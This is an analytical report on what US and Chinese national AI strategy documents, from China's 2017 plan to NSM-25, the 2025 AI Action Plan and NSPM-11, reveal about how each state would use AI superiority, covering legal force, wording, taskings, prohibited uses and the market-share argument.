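# What national strategy documents say states would do with AI superiority

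## What is a national AI strategy document, and how far can it reveal a state's intentions?

A national AI strategy document is a public text in which a government states its aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to achieve them. Dozens of governments have published one since 2017. The US and Chinese strategies receive the closest scrutiny because the two countries have the strongest AI industries and both governments have declared, in different words, that they intend to lead the world in AI.

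There are four main texts. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), or NSM-25. The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) in July 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

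Outsiders read national AI strategy documents to learn what a state would do with superior AI, but they were written mostly for other readers, above all the officials who must carry out a policy and the legislators who fund it.

### Who issues each kind of text, and whom it binds

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum (US) | The president | Federal agencies | Agency heads; also contractors, allies and rivals if the president publishes it |
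| Executive order (US) | The president | Federal agencies, and through them sometimes private parties | Agencies and the public |
| Action plan (US) | Senior White House officials | Nobody, until the president or an agency acts on it | Agencies, companies, voters |
| State Council plan (China) | The cabinet | Ministries and lower governments | Local officials and companies |
| Five-year plan (China) | The Communist Party proposes it and the legislature approves it | All levels of government, with varying strictness | Officials, state firms, investors |
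| White paper | A government or ministry | Nobody | Readers at home and abroad |
| Leader's speech | The leader | Nobody by itself | Depends on the occasion |

The title of an American text has little bearing on its legal force. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion for the president's counsel, found no substantive difference between an executive order and a directive with another title. It cited a letter from President Roosevelt stating a government policy, which lawyers in 1945 had treated as having the force of law despite its informality. Titles also vary by president. National security directives had a different title under each of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

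The Justice Department lawyers also concluded that a directive stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a successor acts. NSM-25 is an example. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14179, he told three advisers to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. The review covered NSM-25, which Biden had issued to fulfil one of the order's sections. The memorandum still remained formally in force for more than sixteen months, until Trump rescinded it in NSPM-11.

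Directives of this kind bind officials. *Presidential Directives* (Relyea, 2003), an earlier survey for Congress, described policy in this setting as "a statement of goals or objectives which a President sets and pursues". Whether such a policy has the force of law depends on the president's authority to issue it, its fit with the Constitution and statutes, and correct procedure. Trump closed NSPM-11 with the customary clause that gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. He also made all of it subject to the availability of appropriations, so Congress has a say over how much of it is carried out.

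Executive orders and security memoranda do differ in how public they are. The government must print orders of general legal effect in its gazette, the Federal Register. Security directives do not appear there, and the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights* estimates that presidents classify about half of them, sometimes for years. A president who publishes one has therefore chosen to let outsiders read it.

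The AI Action Plan has less authority. Trump ordered it in January 2025, but its three signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, described its contents as "policy recommendations". The plan assigns many of these to a lead agency, which needs an order, a budget or its own legal powers to act on them. Trump gave some of them force on the day of publication by signing separate executive orders on AI exports, data centre permits and government purchases of AI.

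Rules in force since July 2012 set out fifteen types of official document for China's party and government bodies (CECC, a US congressional commission, keeps a copy titled *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*). A "notice" passes down matters that lower bodies must carry out, while "opinions" set out views on important problems and ways of handling them. The State Council issued the 2017 plan under a notice, and its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, known as AI Plus, as opinions.

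Neither form works quite like an American directive. Matt Sheehan, writing for the think tank MacroPolo (2018), called the 2017 plan a "wish list" that was far more specific than China's recent five-year plans and in places specified how accurate an AI system should be. According to another MacroPolo page, the plan contained no detailed roadmap to its headline goal for 2030 and worked as a signal to local officials. Both descriptions are accurate, because the State Council specified the products it wanted but left largely open who would supply them and how. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes AI Plus, before the State Council filled in the details, as mostly a "rallying signal" to mobilise resources.

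Speeches are harder to classify. Vice President Vance's remarks at the 2025 Paris AI summit did not bind any agency, but the AI Action Plan quotes them in support of deregulation. In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to study President Xi Jinping's "important sayings", so a Chinese leader's speech is closer to an instruction.

### Five words for being ahead

Governments use several words for superiority as if they were interchangeable. They differ in what would count as having got there.

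"Leadership", the main word in NSM-25, is the mildest term, since it requires other countries to be behind but not weak. It is also the easiest to check, at least in part. The White House wrote that the United States should remain the most attractive destination for the world's talent and home to its most sophisticated computing facilities, and a statistician could investigate both. It also wrote that success would depend on leading in global norms as well as in technology, so a country could have the best AI systems and still fall short.

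In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council used the phrase "first-mover advantage", which a state gains by reaching a new stage of the technology early and profiting from it. The State Council conceded that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, so it hoped to gain this advantage at a stage still to come. The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The industry's size can be measured, but whether China is the primary center is a matter of judgment. *China's next five-year bet*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, raises a similar difficulty about China's newest five-year plan: widespread adoption of AI would not in itself show that the plan had worked, and output per worker would probably be a better test.

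"Dominance" is vaguer. In Executive Order 14179, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" global AI dominance, and defined AI but not dominance. Six months later, his advisers wrote in the AI Action Plan that the country was "in a race to achieve" it, which is hard to reconcile with the order's implication that the US already had it. The plan comes closest to offering a test when it claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. By that test, dominance would mean other countries building on American technology. Trump's own words at the front of the plan, "unquestioned and unchallenged", set a much stricter test, which the US would fail if it had even one serious rival.

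The remaining two words come from NSPM-11. "Overmatch" is a military term for a margin so large that an opponent cannot respond effectively. Trump wrote of continuing to maintain it, but only a war or a very realistic exercise would show whether a state has it. He also promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. "Decisive" implies an advantage big enough to settle a contest, and "enduring" means there is no date when a government could say it had finished. The White House defined eleven terms in the memorandum, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but did not define either of these two.

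Scholars of AI use a similar phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. The shared word "decisive" is no reason to think NSPM-11 draws on that theory. Biden's NSM-25 also uses the phrase "decisive edge", in a sentence about the history of radar and nuclear propulsion.

### Sorting aims, uses and taskings

The broad terms in a strategy document are vague, so it helps to read it sentence by sentence. Some sentences state an aim. Others name a use for AI, such as analysing intelligence. Others are taskings, which instruct a named agency to do something, often by a deadline. Taskings are stronger evidence of a state's intentions than aims, because someone has to spend time or money on them, and actual spending is stronger evidence still.

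In the policy section of NSM-25, Biden declared that the United States must lead the world in using AI responsibly for "appropriate national security functions". This states only an aim. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of functions for later, and no agency would be at fault if the aim were not met.

Later in the same memorandum, Biden told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of AI models. The tests would measure how far a model could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The NSA had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, so this tasking specifies an agency, a deadline and a use. "Offensive" describes the threats the NSA was to test for. Biden gave no order in this passage to attack anyone with AI, though a hasty reader might think he did, and a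 keyword search would have classed the passage as cyberwar.

Small differences in wording also affect how firmly an instruction binds an agency. The NSA "shall develop" its tests, while the Department of Energy, which has a parallel task on nuclear risks, "shall seek to develop" them. Another instruction in NSM-25 explicitly names intelligence analysis as a purpose of new computing facilities, but it is fairly weak because it applies only "where appropriate" and has no deadline.

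Chinese plans need more careful reading. The State Council wrote many of the "focus tasks" of 2017 as commands that don't name who should act, and it set dates for national targets more readily than for particular offices, but that need not mean it was less serious. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *CAPC-CG*, studied 337,038 Chinese central documents from 1949 to 2023 and sorted their paragraphs by the signal each sends to officials: prohibiting, pressuring, authorising, flexible or ambiguous. Three trained coders labelled about 6,000 paragraphs by hand, and a language model trained on those labels did most of the classification. The project draws on the theory that central leaders deliberately mix clear and vague instructions, to hold local governments to some goals and let them improvise on others. The model agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the affirmative instructions in a test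 set, and most of its mistakes there were confusions between "flexible" and "ambiguous". If those categories are hard to tell apart even with a codebook and months of training, a vague sentence in the 2017 plan is poor evidence that the state was hiding its purpose or that it had no serious one.

### What the public texts leave out

Secrecy is the largest limit on what a strategy document can reveal. NSM-25 had a classified annex that dealt, among other things, with countering adversaries' use of AI, and Trump ordered another for NSPM-11, due by 3 September 2026. Plans for what a state would do to an enemy belong in such an annex. American readers know that the annexes exist, but China's document rules provide for three grades of secrecy and do not require the government to disclose that a public plan has a secret companion. A public strategy's silence about a military use is therefore weak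 evidence that the state does not intend it, especially in China's case.

Translation adds further uncertainty. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* distinguishes the Chinese words *bixu* and *yao* ("must") from *ying* ("should"), which is more common in policy documents. The English translation of the 2017 plan uses both "must" and "should", but its readers cannot see which Chinese words these translate. In places the translators also had to add a sentence's subject in brackets. They translated the Chinese phrase for the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies as "civil-military integration", while US officials usually translate it as "military-civil fusion", which sounds much more alarming.

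Strategy documents are also written to influence their readers. In NSM-25, the White House warned that competitors might soon spend sums on research that American developers could not match without government support. That may well have been true, but an official seeking a bigger budget would write the same thing. Rivals read these documents too. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11 from Shanghai, appeared nineteen days after Trump signed it. A boast about enduring advantage may be partly meant to deter such readers. The wording sometimes changes with the audience. In the AI Action Plan, the winner of the race gets "economic and military benefits", while an almost identical sentence on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website promises "economic and security benefits".

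Finally, governments change. Biden signed NSM-25 eighty-eight days before leaving office, so every task in it with a deadline of ninety days or more fell to an administration that did not share its outlook. The memorandum is good evidence of what one set of officials wanted in late 2024, but not of what the United States went on to do. In China, the same party and leader have remained in power since the 2017 plan, but Beijing has added newer plans to it.

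### The main documents by date

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council releases the 2017 plan.
- 24 July 2019: China publishes the defence white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era*.
- 24 October 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes global AI dominance US policy.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
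- August 2025: China's State Council publishes its opinions on AI Plus.
- March 2026: China's legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11 and rescinds NSM-25.

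## What did the 2024 US memorandum want AI leadership for?

NSM-25 is most direct about the purpose of AI leadership at the start of section 3, where it lists three benefits to national security. Leadership would enable "applications directly relevant to the national security mission", unlock economic growth and help the country avoid strategic surprise, such as a rival fielding something Washington had not foreseen. The White House added that American leadership would help like-minded partners limit misuse and accidents and check the spread of "digital authoritarianism".

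Only the first of these reasons concerns what the United States would do with better AI, and it doesn't name any applications. The rest of the memorandum names a few, but it is far more detailed on how to keep the lead.

### The argument from history

In section 1(b) of the memorandum, Biden wrote that American security institutions had "historically triumphed during eras of technological transition". He said they had gained a "decisive edge" by pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, and had used these inventions on the battlefield. He implied that AI is another such transition and that the institutions can win again if they adapt.

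One weakness of the comparison is that the government had funded or guided most of the older technologies, whereas private companies lead in AI. Michael Depp pointed this out in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), line-by-line comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Biden acknowledged the difference two paragraphs after making the comparison, where he placed the recent shift in AI "mostly outside of Government". Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser for AI, discussed its effect in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He said that when the Pentagon paid for a technology, officials understood it well and could shape it, but with frontier AI they had "very little control over what companies put out". He still thought it was good that industry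 was paying.

The older inventions also had obvious uses. Radar detected aircraft, and nuclear propulsion let submarines stay underwater for months. Biden's memorandum focused on frontier models, general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, which have no single use. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, noted that the memorandum mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, which already had significant military and intelligence applications.

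In section 1(f), Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not use AI with "responsible speed". He wrote that giving up the technological edge would harm national security and foreign policy and erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. The passage is more specific about what the United States would lose by falling behind than about what it would do if it stayed ahead.

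Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, raised the same fear when he presented the memorandum at the National Defense University. He said the country could have the best team and lose because it "didn't put it on the field" (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He warned that AI could erode advantages in space and undersea operations that had taken decades to build.

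Biden never named China in the memorandum, as Allen and Goldston observed, although Sullivan did so repeatedly in his speech. In December 2024, Buchanan said the administration's priorities included using AI in the competition with China and "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own". The second aim is more aggressive than staying ahead, and it does not appear in the public text of NSM-25.

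### Three objectives, two measures of success

Section 2 of the memorandum sets three objectives. The United States must lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Its government must harness powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security. The United States must also keep building a "stable and responsible framework" for governing AI internationally, with a wide range of allies and partners.

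The White House set two measures of success for the third objective, the "preeminence" of American technology and leadership on global norms. These can conflict. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS pointed out that American controls on which countries may import advanced chips had raised fears that Washington would decide alone who gets advanced AI. Some governments had responded by trying to depend less on American technology. In his account, a policy meant to protect preeminence was reducing the trust the United States needed to lead on norms.

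Biden did not order anyone to track progress on either measure. Seven agencies had to report every year for at least five years on what they had done to carry out their assigned tasks. The closest thing to a test of the lead itself was a single economic assessment of the private AI industry's competitive advantage, which the president's chief economic policy adviser was to coordinate within 180 days. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy on norms, including guidance on how to deal with competitors.

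### The uses it names

Very few passages in NSM-25 connect AI to a particular job.

The clearest military or intelligence use is intelligence analysis. It was one of the purposes of the computing facilities that agencies were to build for frontier AI. The White House listed it alongside "relevant scientific research domains", but did not say which sciences it meant or what the analysts would look for.

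A second idea is that agencies should share AI. In section 1(g) Biden suggested that general-purpose systems might replace many of the single-purpose tools that agencies had built. He later told the Department of Defense (since renamed the Department of War) and the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidance so that several agencies could research, buy and use such systems together. These passages describe how to supply the government with AI more cheaply, but not what any agency would do with it.

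Similarly, the memorandum says the government "must invest in and proactively enable" the joint development and use of AI with selected allies. But it then directs the Department of Defense only to study within 150 days whether this is feasible, and to include a list of potential partner countries and some concepts for joint work.

The most specific use is for biosecurity. Within 240 days, agencies building AI on biological and chemical data were to support tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, checking the work customers send to remotely operated laboratories, and developing medical countermeasures. These uses are all defensive, and most would fit a health ministry's remit.

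In reactions collected by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Sam Bresnick also noted that the White House had not specified any military applications that the most advanced AI would make possible. He thought frontier models had clear potential in logistics and in helping commanders make decisions, but that this was still largely unproven. The memorandum did not mention smaller models that run on drones and other hardware, although these already had many applications.

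Officials gave somewhat more detail when they spoke. Sullivan said AI was already changing logistics, the detection of cyber vulnerabilities and how analysts put intelligence together. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an unnamed senior official listed cybersecurity, counter-intelligence and logistics. Most of this is support work. Sullivan also expected AI to "transform the way our military trains and fights", but did not say how.

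An official said at the briefing that the classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", which gives some reason to doubt that it contains the missing uses. Some American uses may still be in it, since Biden described its subject as "additional sensitive national security issues", and a plan for countering a rival's AI could well involve using AI against that rival.

A simpler explanation is that the officials did not yet know what frontier AI would be good for, which would have made a long list of military uses hard to write. One of them told reporters that experiments would "tease out" which missions suited which systems. Sullivan said he had met experts who expected AI to keep growing exponentially within the decade and others who thought it had plateaued or soon would, and that he had to prepare the government for the whole range.

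### What it orders in detail

The instructions for protecting and enlarging the lead are much more exact. The table lists some of them, with due dates counted from 24 October 2024.

| Subject | Who had to act | Instruction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | State, Defense and Homeland Security | Use all available legal authorities to help bring AI and chip experts to the US | Ongoing |
| Talent | National security adviser | Convene agencies to explore faster visas for applicants working with sensitive technologies | 22 January 2025 |
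| Computing and power | White House chief of staff's office | Coordinate faster permits for AI infrastructure, including clean energy and power lines | None |
| Espionage | National Security Council staff and Director of National Intelligence | Review intelligence priorities so that agencies better identify threats to the AI and chip industries | 22 January 2025 |
| Supply chain | Director of National Intelligence | List critical points and the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them | 22 April 2025 |
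| General testing | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| Nuclear risk | Department of Energy | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| Biological and chemical risk | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Prepare a roadmap for classified evaluations | 22 May 2025 |

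Biden wrote that the United States must keep developing the world's most sophisticated AI chips, and he relied mainly on recruiting foreign experts and guarding the industry against spies. He also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to AI training techniques or advances in hardware. The memorandum calls the most valuable things to steal "critical technical artifacts". These include a model's weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training it. Janet Egan of CNAS explained that an adversary who steals the weights does not need the expensive computers that produced them, so the American lead in computing would matter little.

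The AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, was to test whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by themselves, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. As an unusual precaution, the order for the biological and chemical roadmap required officials to make sure that nobody would misconstrue the evaluations as "offensive capability development". This was evidently because testing how much an AI model helps with making a weapon can look to a foreign government like making one.

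Agencies may have lacked the means to carry out the memorandum's detailed orders. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight deliverables that the AI Safety Institute was fully or partly responsible for, and wrote that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. CSIS read the verb "coordinate" in the passage on permits as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the real power. The expansion under discussion was large. Sullivan spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years to a total national generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts.

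### What agencies could not do with AI

The same day, the administration published a companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Biden had ordered it in NSM-25, and it covered every kind of AI used in national security systems, including the older kinds that he had passed over in the memorandum. It is the plainest public statement of what his administration would refuse to do with AI. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

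- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised rights that the Constitution and US law protect;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
- detect or infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting government staff;
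- infer religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers;
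- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Seven of the nine bans have a qualifier that still allows part of the practice. For example, a ban on "unlawfully" suppressing speech adds little to existing law. An agency could also let AI estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, provided that it had tested the system and that trained people oversaw the result. The ban on nuclear decisions is among the firmest, and it covers both the information that reaches the president and the execution of an order. It may also have been meant as a message to China, since Allen and Goldston thought American officials had probably raised the subject with Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

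A longer set of rules applied to "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. The White House presumed a use to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
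- determining a person's immigration classification;
- activities that the government's rules for civilian AI already listed as sensitive, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons;
- operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risks unintended behaviour, spreads by itself, or damages or disrupts critical infrastructure;
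- using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

This second list is better evidence of what officials expected agencies to do. NSM-25 mentions offensive cyber operations only as a danger to test for. In the companion text, the White House set rules for American agencies' use of AI-driven malware that can spread by itself or damage infrastructure, rather than forbidding it. That doesn't prove that any agency had such software, because careful lawyers also write rules for things that may never happen, but the White House did treat it as something an agency might legitimately want.

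Autonomous weapons are on neither list. A single sentence leaves them to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. When a reporter on the background call asked whether the United States would consider banning lethal autonomous weapons, the officials did not answer yes or no, but referred to the directive, the new framework and a non-binding declaration with about 60 signatories.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange for human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the practice would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules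 for National Security* noted that waivers did not extend to the prohibited uses. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents were meant to regulate sensitive uses of AI rather than ban them, without slowing the race with China.

### Would the rules slow the agencies down?

The administration argued that restrictions on AI would help agencies move faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," Sullivan said, and he compared the new rules to early railway safety standards, which had allowed trains to run faster. An official on the press call said that agencies experimented less when they did not know what the law allowed. Allen and Goldston found this persuasive and added that government employees fear for their careers if they break a rule they didn't know about, so a clear list of what is forbidden makes everything else safer to try.

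None of them offered figures. The argument is plausible for the prohibited uses, since complying with a short list takes little work. It is less convincing for the high-impact uses, where an agency had to complete assessments and tests it could previously have skipped.

Other analysts disagreed about what was holding the government back. Emelia Probasco of CSET partly blamed procurement, saying that the process for licensing generative AI services was "still too slow", and added that too few members of the armed forces had seen what the technology might do for them. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that the American lead "doesn't amount to much" if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

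His colleague Caleb Withers put more weight on the technology's limits. He wrote that security agencies had an "understandably low tolerance" for the shortcomings of current models, and that significant problems remained with the models' reliability and with explaining their output. On this view, faster contracts would deliver systems that agencies could not yet trust with important work. Scharre also saw some of this danger, and singled out Biden's sentence about harm that could occur "even without malicious intent" because so much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind.

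Biden had ordered work on both problems. A procurement group was to recommend ways to buy AI faster, and the testing programme was to find the models' faults. CSIS doubted that orders would be enough to speed up buying. Agencies had known for years that their hiring and purchasing rules kept AI out, and had struggled to change them.

Civil liberties lawyers had the opposite complaint. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said the approach lacked transparency and independent oversight. The framework's text supports him on oversight. The officials who oversaw an agency's use of AI reported to that agency's leaders. The chief AI officer's duties included promoting AI and removing barriers to it, but the same officer could also grant the waivers and carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system.

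Owen Daniels of CSET thought the restraints were also meant to influence other countries. He called the memorandum one of several "costly signals" that the United States would develop military AI responsibly, and left open whether competitors would believe them. Such a signal is convincing only if it is hard to take back. Buchanan predicted in December 2024 that there would be "far more continuity than not" under Trump, but in June 2026 the White House cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence. The replacement has no comparable list of prohibited uses, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response from a privacy advocacy group.

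## What does "dominance" mean in the 2025 US AI Action Plan?

Trump made "dominance" the aim of US AI policy by executive order in January 2025, while NSM-25, which used the milder word "leadership", was still in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) says dominance is meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order also gave three advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving dominance, and they produced the AI Action Plan.

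The AI Action Plan makes its main claim in two sentences. At the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology, which he describes as a "national security imperative". In the introduction, his advisers argue very briefly that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily.

### The ecosystem argument

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

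1. The country whose chips, models and applications have the most users has the largest AI ecosystem.
2. Developers and customers prefer technology that many others already use, so a lead in users tends to grow.
3. The most widely used technology becomes the global standard.
4. The country that sets the standard gains economic and military benefits.
5. The United States should therefore get as much of the world as possible to use American AI.

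The Action Plan does not define an ecosystem or explain why a lead in users would last. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, came close to a definition in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He described the race as one to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share". *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, gives a reason the lead would last. Its main example is Nvidia, which ties its chips to its own software, CUDA. AI developers prefer CUDA, so they keep buying the chips.

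### Does market share bring the benefits?

The best evidence on this is *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. It compares China with a bloc of the United States and its main allies across eight layers of technology.

| Layer | Who is ahead | One relevant figure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by far | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
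| Energy | China | By 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres using American chips, more than double the projected US capacity |
| Semiconductors | US and allies, by far | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times the advanced chip capacity of Huawei and SMIC |
| Cloud computing | US and allies, by far | US AI firms spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2025 |
| AI models | Level | Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months since 2023, but lead in downloads of open models |
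| Networks | US and allies, slightly | China matches the bloc in global sales of mobile network radio equipment |
| Connected devices | China, by far | China accounted for 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | US and allies, by far | No Chinese vendor of online business software earns over $1 billion a year from it |

Which country has the largest ecosystem depends on what the ecosystem includes. Krishnan's list of chips, models and applications leaves out both layers that China dominates, including the magnets and batteries that robots need. Much of the Western strength in the table isn't American, since US companies rely on Asian and European firms to make their advanced chips.

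The claim that a lead in users grows by itself holds for only some layers of the AI stack. It holds for chips and business software, which are expensive to replace. Customers can switch AI models far more easily, and many companies use several at once. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' routine work to cheaper Chinese models. In 2025 Chinese developers accounted for 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and American developers for 31%. The AI Action Plan had expressed hope that American open models would become global standards in parts of business and research.

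The Chinese developers' success in attracting users also counts against the claim that users bring economic benefits. Rhodium Group found that free downloads generate little direct revenue, and some Chinese firms have begun demanding separate agreements from large commercial users.

The evidence on whether market share shapes standards is mixed. Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. In 2025 Brazil, India and several European countries signalled that they would follow China in reserving a disputed band of radio spectrum for mobile broadband, whereas the United States had chosen Wi-Fi. This suggests that market share influences standards, but India has been moving away from Chinese suppliers, so something else must have influenced its choice.

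The step from market share to military benefits is the weakest because the Action Plan gives no mechanism for it. Its section on the Pentagon says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to remain the leading military power. By that account, the benefit comes from how American forces use AI and has little to do with foreign customers. A case from 2026 fits this account better than the ecosystem argument. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which Americans could see China's weaknesses but China could not see theirs. The public could buy only a heavily restricted version of the model, so this advantage did not come from market share.

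Sales could still help indirectly, by paying for research and keeping money from rivals. Krishnan defended selling some chips to China by saying the sales would take revenue from Huawei. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same event that such sales would help China build better models.

### A race without an agreed finish

The 2025 US AI Action Plan says the country must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". In popular memory, the space race ended in July 1969, when Americans landed on the Moon. No rival could undo that landing, whereas a country has to defend a market share every year.

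David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, did propose a threshold for winning. At a conference in June 2025, he said that if American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. The next month he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the AI market, and added that if Huawei had 80%, "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He did not explain what a result between the two would mean.

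The United States had probably already met his first target when he set it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the US held 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China 15%. Most of the remaining tenth very likely ran on American chips, as did some of China's share.

Officials have since used other measures. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, though this would be hard to do for Chinese systems. Michael Kratsios, another signatory, preferred stock market values. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he offered as proof of the American lead the fact that the biggest US AI and chip companies were each worth more than the entire FTSE 100, the index of London's largest firms. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks warned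 that July that the US was in danger of losing the race because a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had beaten leading American systems on several benchmarks. Benchmarks measure ability, so he was describing a different race from the one for market share. The plan calls for winning both, since its first pillar opens with the demand that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world".

CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* offers a better comparison from the same period, the wider space contest. Countries also competed over satellites, ground stations, prices, technical standards and ties with developing countries, and communications networks became a way to make other states dependent. This wider contest is much closer to what the drafters had in mind for AI, but it had no moment of victory like the Moon landing.

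### What Americans would do with AI

The Action Plan predicts in its introduction that AI will help Americans discover materials, make new drugs, find new sources of energy and read ancient scrolls that nobody has been able to read. Its first two pillars, on innovation and infrastructure, contain proposals for achieving some of this.

The AI Action Plan says that slow adoption by large organisations, especially in health care, is holding the economy back more than any shortage of AI tools. It calls for regulators to create test sites where companies can try out AI quickly and share the results. NIST, the federal standards agency, would measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as energy and farming.

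In manufacturing, the AI Action Plan covers drones, self-driving cars and robots, some of which have defence uses. It proposes only investment through existing programmes and a meeting about supply chains. The supply problem is serious. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

The AI Action Plan promises workers that AI will complement their labour, not replace it. That promise is evidently less certain than it sounds, because a few pages later the plan calls for the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose jobs to AI and to prepare for a range of possible effects on employment.

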